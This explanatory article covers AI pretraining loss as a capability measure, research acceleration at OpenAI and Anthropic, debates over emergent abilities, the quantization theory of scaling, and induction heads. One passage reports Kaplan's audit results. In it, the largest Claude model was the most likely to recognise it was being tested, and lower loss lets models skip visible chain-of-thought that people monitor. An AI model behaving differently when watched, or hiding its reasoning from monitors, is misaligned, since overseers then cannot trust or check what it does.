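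One explanation is that OpenAI had saved up about two years of improvements. In a comment on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls this the null hypothesis to beat and points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. That leaves enough time to fix the old problems, apply the accumulated research and use the computing power that had built up.

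The losses fit this account. GPT-4o scored 0.904 and o3 0.902, barely better than GPT-4. In February 2025 OpenAI released a model with a clearly lower loss, GPT-4.5 at 0.876, but later models went back to weaker bases. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's reading of the chart, GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is at about the level of GPT-4.5, so part of the sudden fall was OpenAI returning to a level it had reached fourteen months earlier. The loss had also dropped sharply before, by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

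A second explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

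This makes AI assistance a plausible cause of the continuing fall at OpenAI, but the timing fits poorly with it causing the break. A model released in February or March 2026 depended on research from 2025 and earlier, and METR thought other factors probably mattered more at Anthropic in late 2025.

The third possibility, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, is that the break is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train on more code, so they might have improved at predicting code without improving as much at everything else. The evidence so far is mostly against this. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, calculated the losses of open-weight models (those anyone can download) on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which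 suggests that loss on code is a reasonable measure of prediction more generally, although Ivanov's models are not OpenAI's.

Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026. According to 机器之心, they went from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a fall of 0.034 in almost two years. Its best model was at 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased one reached 0.225 in November, a fall of 0.025 in seven months. Each company uses its own code for the test, so only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes. METR finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never gone flat. This is what we would expect under the first explanation, in which OpenAI's break looks so sharp because it followed a pause.

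### Same loss, different scores

Testing whether lower loss brings more ability requires a measure of ability. Single benchmarks compare old and new models poorly because they tend to be too easy for the new ones or too hard for the old ones. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into an aggregate measure of language model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

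The method comes from educational testing, and Ho, Denain and colleagues set it out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, for how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. It should score 73% if s(C − D) is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

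The scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale is fixed by two temperatures. Equal steps represent equal differences in ability only within the statistical model, so a ten-point gain near 130 may not be the same increase in ability as a ten-point gain near 170.

Kaplan used Anthropic's internal version of the index in his reply to Pachocki. 机器之心 reproduces the scores alongside the losses:

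| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score (Anthropic's version) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

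GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. Epoch AI's own figures, about 129 and 147, are a little closer together, but their error ranges are far apart. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored twelve points less, so a limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Lower loss still helped. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model, so the comparison is fairly clean, although their later training may also have differed. The most recent models in the table combine lower loss with more reward training, so their scores can't be credited to either one alone.

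The same split may explain a puzzle in METR's findings. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows ability improving faster from February 2026, though OpenAI's loss may have begun falling several times faster then. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offer a possible reason in a METR note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll describes in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, as in a long chain of thought. Loss can't reflect this, because a model must predict each token of the test text immediately. Pachocki himself notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity.

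On this account, OpenAI's models first improved by making better use of their output while loss stayed flat, and later more of the improvement came from lower loss. Total improvement could then be steady, and Epoch finds that frontier scores on its index have risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024. But for the line to stay straight, gains from one source must have slowed at about the time gains from the other sped up. The note gives no independent evidence that this happened, and METR treats such notes as unfinished work with less review than its reports. The hypothesis is still reasonable. The index may also be too coarse to show a break so soon.

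Kaplan agrees with Pachocki that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit, because it doesn't reflect the effects of reward training and is easy to manipulate. A developer could raise the measured loss without making the product any worse, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of a run or by adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

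Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reward training on smaller models, which he thinks is more dangerous. Among four Claude models that went through later training at around the same time, those with stronger base models behaved better in an automated audit. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. He concedes that this evidence is preliminary, since the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. He also acknowledges OpenAI's finding that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out a chain of thought, which leaves less for people to monitor.

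### Progress at a fixed loss

GPT-4o and o3 show that ability can rise without lower loss, but they are only one pair, and reasoning models arrived between their releases. Ivanov estimated how fast this happens more generally, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model, after adjusting the losses for differences between tokenizers.

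The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. It predicts that when two models' bases have the same loss, a model released a year later will score 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as overall progress (interval 35% to 75%).

Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. This assumes that the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models, which he thinks is far from certain. Under a real cap, developers would shift effort from pretraining to everything else, so the progress that doesn't depend on lower loss might speed up. The release date in his equation also reflects anything that improved over those eighteen months. That certainly includes better reward training, but it could also include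 changes to pretraining data that make a base model easier to train further without lowering its loss.

The estimate is much lower than the gain from GPT-4o to o3, which was about 18 points on Epoch's scale in eleven months. Ivanov studied only models that already reason at length, so he measured how fast reasoning models improve. The switch to reasoning brought a separate, one-time gain.

### Better data and better model design

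Scaling laws shift as training improves, whether through better text or better model design. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks this progress is so fast that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute is.

Patel and Han tried to separate the two kinds of improvement. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models using recipes and text from different years, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text. Because a model has lower loss on text that resembles its training data, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions.

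With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in model design had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, a developer using the 2025 model design and data could match the 2019 result with about one forty-fourth of the compute. The 2019 collection contained only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers had trained classifiers to select the pages that most improve a model.

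These models were tiny. Training Chinchilla took almost 60,000 times as much compute, and Patel and Han are cautious about extending the results to larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The experiment also could not measure some of the benefits of better design, because much design work has gone into keeping large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and those problems don't occur in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

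The result is stronger evidence about the source of past gains than about the source of future ones. Curation can improve a fixed supply of human text only so much. AI companies now add large amounts of synthetic text, which is written by models, but Patel and Han did not test whether it can sustain the gains when curation no longer can. If it can't, they expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall.

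## What it means for an ability to emerge

People who call an ability of a language model "emergent" can mean any of three things: that nobody trained the model for it, that it appears abruptly as models grow, or that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. Popular usage, as *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes it, combines suddenness with the lack of explicit teaching. But an ability can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others:

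- **Untrained but gradual.** GPT-3 set a record on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA with no training aimed at it, just a few examples in the prompt. Scores had risen smoothly with model size.
- **Abrupt but trained.** Researchers fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions. Writing the steps helped only in models with about 40 million parameters or more.
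- **Unpredictable but not abrupt.** On some tasks, scores fall as models grow and then recover, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. Anyone extrapolating from the falling part of the curve would predict the wrong direction, even if there is no sudden jump anywhere.

The trivia and addition examples and the most widely used definition of emergence come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Other definitions are still in use, so people who agree on the evidence can disagree about whether an ability emerged. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counts hallucination and even scaling laws as emergent phenomena, although scaling laws describe predictable trends. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines emergence as the behaviour a model approaches as its size, data and training steps all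 go to infinity, which doesn't require the behaviour to appear suddenly or unexpectedly.

### The 2022 evidence

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They add that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

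They collected examples from published results, mainly for five model families: GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. Many of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by a large group of researchers. The models saw a few worked examples in the prompt, or sometimes one, and had no further training. These are some of the points at which scores left chance:

| Task | First model above chance | Training compute (FLOP) | Next smaller model in the family |
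|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7 billion |
| BIG-Bench arithmetic | LaMDA, 68 billion | about 10²³ | 29 billion |
| MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.1 billion |
| Word in Context (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62 billion |

The last column matters for the claim that abilities emerge abruptly. Gopher has no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so its MMLU score could have climbed steadily over that fortyfold range without anyone seeing it. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic is much harder to explain this way, because the larger model is only twice the size of the smaller one.

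The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers build and train the models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, with 137 and 175 billion parameters, scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion scored above chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A threshold in their table is therefore specific to a family of models rather than fixed by the task.

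### How a metric can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Many benchmarks use exact match, which gives a point only if every token of the answer is correct. A model can therefore get much better at producing individual tokens before its score rises.

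Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p and that errors are independent. An answer of L tokens is then entirely right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token (−ln p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4.0 | 0.6% |
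| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Suppose a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with independent probability p, and an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the average number of wrong tokens from five to three but adds less than three percentage points to the score. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts that number from three to one and adds 32 points. If p rises steadily with model size, a graph of the score against size looks flat and then rises sharply.

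A small test makes the flat part look even flatter. At p = 0.5, a model answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test and appearing unable to do a task that it occasionally does.

A jump of this kind is abrupt but can still be predictable. Someone who had measured p in the small models and extrapolated it could have predicted the rise in the score.

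The formula is a simplification, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because errors are not independent and tend to cluster in hard questions. If a model gets every token right on half the questions and has p = 0.6 on the other half, its average p is 0.8, but it gets about 50% of whole answers right instead of the 10.7% in the table. Real curves can therefore be much less sharp than the formula suggests.

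### Testing the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact matches counted as correct and answers had four or five digits, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest model. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct an answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

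They also made the test larger. With enough questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the sudden jump became a gradual rise without any change of metric.

Their second test used the published BIG-Bench results. At most five of the 39 metrics showed any sign of emergence, and just two accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent. These two were exact match and multiple-choice grading, which gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. Chance could also have produced some of the jumps, since about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations in which a jump could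 appear.

In the last test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to emerge suddenly in the same networks. They got a similar effect by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake.

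The image experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that a metric caused any particular jump in a language model. The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, and it notes that the researchers could not run PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which supplied several of the original examples.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022 and called it incomplete. On three BIG-Bench tasks that required written answers, the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with simulations in which BLEU and ROUGE also change sharply when the error per token changes only slightly, so partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth score.

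### When a smooth metric misleads

A smooth metric can also improve while a model gets no better at the task. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the true value (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

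Suppose two models are guessing on a four-option exam. The first picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 100%. Its Brier score is 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. The second gives each option 25%, so it scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 every time. The second model's average Brier score is half the first's, but both would get a quarter of the questions right on average.

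Wei and colleagues examined three multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy had jumped with scale, and found that the loss on the correct answer had been falling before the jump. But the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options had both been rising, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two diverged only at the scale where accuracy began to rise. Below that scale, the models had mostly become less overconfident as they grew, which is an improvement but not the ability the tasks were meant to measure.

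This weakens the metric objection for multiple-choice tasks, but much less for the arithmetic results, where getting more digits right is progress on the task itself.

### A threshold in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, using models trained on the same English and Chinese text with the same tokenizer. During training, the researchers repeatedly tested three large models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They also trained 28 smaller models to completion.

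Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

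The researchers repeated the MMLU and C-Eval tests with two smooth metrics. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved before that, but only towards 0.75, the score for assigning each option a probability of 25%. So the choice of metric did not create the threshold on these exams.

Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If loss falls with the number of parameters N as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, and the ability requires a loss below η, then it appears once

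N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Here L∞ is the loss an infinitely large model would still have, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. In this way, a smooth fall in loss can produce a definite model size at which an ability first appears.

Scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, so the threshold is a bend in the curve rather than a jump. Even so, all 28 smaller runs scored near chance on the four hard benchmarks, so their scores alone gave no basis for predicting how the larger models would perform.

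Scores on a reading test called RACE improved from the start, while scores on MMLU did not. Du and colleagues suggest that this is because MMLU is harder, since it requires knowledge from memory, while RACE supplies the article that contains the answer. Small models may instead fail MMLU because they haven't learned to answer with the letter of an option, but this seems less likely because RACE uses a similar format.

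The 2.2 figure applies only to their text and tokenizer. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which models with equal loss had equal ability, even with different network designs and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. This rule covers only pretraining, so it does not extend to finished models such as GPT-4o and o3, whose abilities differ despite almost equal losses.

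### Runs that differ only by chance

Graphs of ability against scale usually show one training run at each size, because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models handling the longer numbers well and others failing badly. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size.

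Random variation between training runs could make a gradual change look like a threshold. Suppose the chance of a successful run is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive model sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size might easily get two failures followed by two successes and conclude that the ability requires a model of at least the third size. Another researcher, using different seeds, might find the ability at the second size.

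The researchers also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure that still reflects whether the whole answer is likely to be right. The results again fell into two groups, so the split was not an effect of exact-match scoring.

There was still a minimum size. Models with a single layer never handled the longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them, although they added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly. Some runs first succeeded at three layers, but most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that also requires a minimum number of layers, and presents it as a strong counterexample to the mirage argument. It does show that some abilities have a strict minimum size. But a single successful run at a large size doesn't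 show that this size is the minimum, because smaller models might have succeeded with other seeds.

There is less evidence from real language models. Zhao and colleagues could not afford to pretrain one 80 times, so they took Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, randomised its final layers and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When a tenth of the mixture was MMLU, runs of the version with half a billion parameters split into two groups: some scored near zero, and others reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached about that level or higher. The groups differed mostly in whether a model had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, which is a much more basic ability than knowing the subject.

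Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of small language models whose makers had published ten complete training runs at each size, with snapshots taken throughout. They tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct next token in simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence. This probability stayed very low for much of a run and then rose sharply between two consecutive snapshots, usually about 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at a different time in each run, and in some small models it never came. It came earlier on average in larger models, and all ten runs at both 160 and 410 million parameters learned the repetition task.

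These jumps appear in probability, which is a smooth metric, so exact-match scoring can't explain them. The researchers traced them to internal changes in how the network uses earlier tokens. However, they mainly followed one example at a time, and averaging over many examples that jump at different moments would give a smoother curve. The models were also small and the tasks elementary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence, but that researchers have also observed sharp transitions directly in continuous measures during single training runs.

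### Why whole answers matter

Even when the choice of metric causes a jump in scores, the jump can matter to the people using the model. Adding 4,237 and 2,518 gives 6,755. An answer of 1,755 is only one digit away by token edit distance, but it is wrong by 5,000. Likewise, a program with one wrong token may not run.

The effect is greater for longer tasks because small errors build up. Raising the share of correct steps from 99% to 99.9% lifts the chance of finishing a 200-step task without a mistake from about 13% to about 82%. Most people would call the model unreliable before that improvement and useful after it.

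*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a binary metric but improves gradually under a finer one. The answer depends on the purpose, and Schaeffer and colleagues also say that the best metric depends on what people want. A researcher who wants to know whether something changed abruptly inside the model needs the finer metric. For someone deciding whether a model can do a job, or whether it has become dangerous, the binary score is often closer to what matters, and the finer metric is useful mainly as an early warning.

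### Which claims survive

The claim that nobody trained for these abilities is mostly true, but it is the least surprising of the three. Pretraining text contains arithmetic and exam questions, so "untrained" can only mean that nobody chose the skill as a target. The claim is less true of recent models than of GPT-3, because developers now use reward training to improve models' mathematics and programming directly.

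There is evidence of abrupt improvement on particular tasks and in particular training runs, but little evidence that language models improve this way in general. Exact-match scoring, small test sets and large gaps between model sizes probably explain many of the jumps reported in 2022. But they can't explain the thresholds that Du and colleagues found under smooth metrics, or the sudden changes within Pythia's training runs. The random-seed experiments suggest that even a real jump in one run can be part of a gradual change in the probability that a run succeeds.

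Unpredictability is the part of the definition of emergence that holds up best, if it means that smaller models' scores don't reliably predict larger models' scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss and found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Better metrics reduce this unpredictability but don't eliminate it.

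Some of this unpredictability may reflect poor experiments on small models. Lourie and colleagues found in 2026 that small models are unusually sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law, but with 256 they found an accurate one. That result concerns loss, and how far better tuning would help predict abilities is an open question. An ability that could not be predicted from scores might also have been predictable from other measurements.

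The most defensible definition of an emergent ability is an ability that smaller models lack, that larger models have, and that the smaller models' scores did not predict. The change doesn't have to be sudden.

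## How sudden abilities can form while average error falls smoothly

A model can learn a skill abruptly with no visible change in its loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens and few of them depend on that skill. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit addition. Before the model can add, it gives the right answer a probability of about 0.001, for a loss of 6.9 on that token. Once it can add, the probability is close to 1 and the loss is close to zero. The model's score on an addition test rises from almost nothing to almost 100%, but its average loss falls by only 6.9 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.0000069. Even the small gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is about 8,000 times as large. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) likewise note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on a loss curve.

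Models also tend to learn such a rarely needed skill late. In a batch of a million training tokens, about one token trains addition, while 10,000 train a skill that matters for one token in a hundred.

If a model learns thousands of rare skills at different times, the tiny drops could blend into a smooth curve.

### A theory of discrete skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derived a scaling law from this idea. They call each indivisible piece of skill or knowledge a quantum, after Max Planck's packets of energy, and they make three assumptions:

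1. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and scaling up lets them learn more.
3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law.

Under the third assumption, the share of tokens that need the skill ranked k is

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each token depends on a single skill, and that its loss is b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

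L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …] ≈ a + constant × n^−α

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose skill the model still lacks. It shrinks in proportion to n^−α, so the loss above the floor a follows a power law too. If α is 1, for example, the frequencies fall as 1/k²:

| Rank of skill | Share of tokens that need it | Removable loss left after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 39% |
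| 10 | 0.61% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 0.061% |

Each time the number of skills grows tenfold, the removable loss falls to about a tenth. The thousandth skill matters for only 0.6 tokens in a million, so learning it barely changes the average loss, even though it greatly improves the predictions of those tokens. Loss falls much more slowly in real language models, where Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083. At that rate, ten times as many skills would remove only about 17% of the removable loss.

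The theory assumes that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a model ten times as large learns ten times as many skills, and loss falls as a power of model size, with exponent α. It also assumes that a model must see some minimum number of examples of each skill to learn it. Rarer skills need more text to supply those examples, so the exponent for data is smaller, at α/(α+1).

The evidence for that last prediction is mixed. In the 2020 scaling laws, the exponent for data was larger than the one for parameters, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Chinchilla's exponents are in the predicted order, and given its parameter exponent of 0.34, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, not far from the fitted 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The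 theory also treats parameters and data as separate bottlenecks, although developers can trade one for the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) modifies the theory so that model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit how many skills a model can learn.

### The evidence for discrete skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask required a small network to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an odd or an even number. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following a power law. The average loss fell as a power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, roughly from the most to the least frequent subtask. The mechanism therefore works when the data have the structure the theory assumes, but the researchers had built that structure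 into the task.

Michaud and colleagues found a less tidy pattern in real text when they measured the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about ten million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens draw on several quanta, just as many genes contribute to a person's height. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run at each size, so some abrupt drops could be noise.

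They then looked for the quanta themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions. Many groups made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numbered sequence, whatever the numbers were. The theory predicts that group sizes fall off with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24. These agree only because the uncertainty is at least 0.2, and a method that imprecise would also fit quite different theories.

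The strict form of the first assumption is probably wrong. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and describes networks as learning many quanta gradually and in parallel, instead of finishing one before starting the next.

### Following individual tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested the adding-up idea on a much larger scale. They carried out more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. They followed the loss on individual tokens of held-out text and fitted an S-shaped curve to each one:

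loss = final level + drop × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(t − τ)))]

Here t is the amount of training, λ sets how steep the drop is, and τ is the moment halfway down the drop, which they call the token's learning time. They repeated the analysis, replacing t first with the amount of data and then with model size.

The loss on most tokens stayed flat, fell over a fairly short interval, then levelled off. When the researchers aligned these drops by learning time, the average shape was nearly the same for tokens learned early and late, and for web text, mathematics and code. The learning times varied enormously. Many tokens were learned early, and the number learned later tailed off roughly as a power law. The researchers then replaced each token's drop with the average drop, placed at that token's learning time. The sum of these drops closely matched the rate at which the overall loss fell, whether they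 varied training time, data or model size.

As one would expect, the models learned common tokens before rare ones, and general text before code. They also learned to predict tokens that need only a few words of context before those that need a long stretch.

Curves that fit every token well will add up to the right total, so the match between the sum and the overall curve is less convincing than two experiments in which the researchers changed the training data. In one, they trained a model on arithmetic expressions, with equal numbers of each length from one to ten. The model learned the short expressions first, and its average loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of following a power law. So the power law depends on the mix of easy and hard material in the training data. In the other, they gave extra weight to text containing many tokens that a model was due to learn next, and the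 loss on held-out text fell 11% faster.

These results are good evidence for half of Michaud's theory, that a smooth loss curve combines many local drops at different times and gets its shape from their timing. They are much weaker evidence for the other half, that models learn each skill all at once. An S-curve has a midpoint even when the loss falls slowly, and fitting a single S-curve to each token captures its largest drop and ignores the smaller ones. Tokens are also not skills, since predicting one token may require several regularities. Wang and colleagues suggest that a token's learning time depends on the last one the model learns.

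Their work also partly addresses the worry about noise. In the examples they show, the loss on a given token fell at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. Two models they trained on different mixtures of the arithmetic expressions learned the test examples in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.87. The order varied more among examples learned late. That fits the random-seed experiments of Zhao and colleagues, in which some runs learned a hard skill and others did not.

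### Induction heads

In a few cases, researchers have identified the mechanism inside a network that produces a sudden gain. The best-known example in language models is the induction head, an attention head that works with another head in an earlier layer to continue repeated text. Attention heads are components of a Transformer that copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

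Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The tokenizer splits "The Dursleys" into four tokens, ending in "urs" and "leys". When the name comes up again and the text has reached "urs", the two heads predict the next token as follows:

1. At every position, the earlier head has already copied in information about the token before it. The first "leys" therefore carries a marker that "urs" came before it.
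2. At the new "urs", the induction head finds the earlier position with a matching marker, which is the first "leys".
3. It copies "leys" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

This works for any sequence, including random tokens that the model has never seen together, which a stored list of common phrases could not handle. In-context learning needs general rules of this kind.

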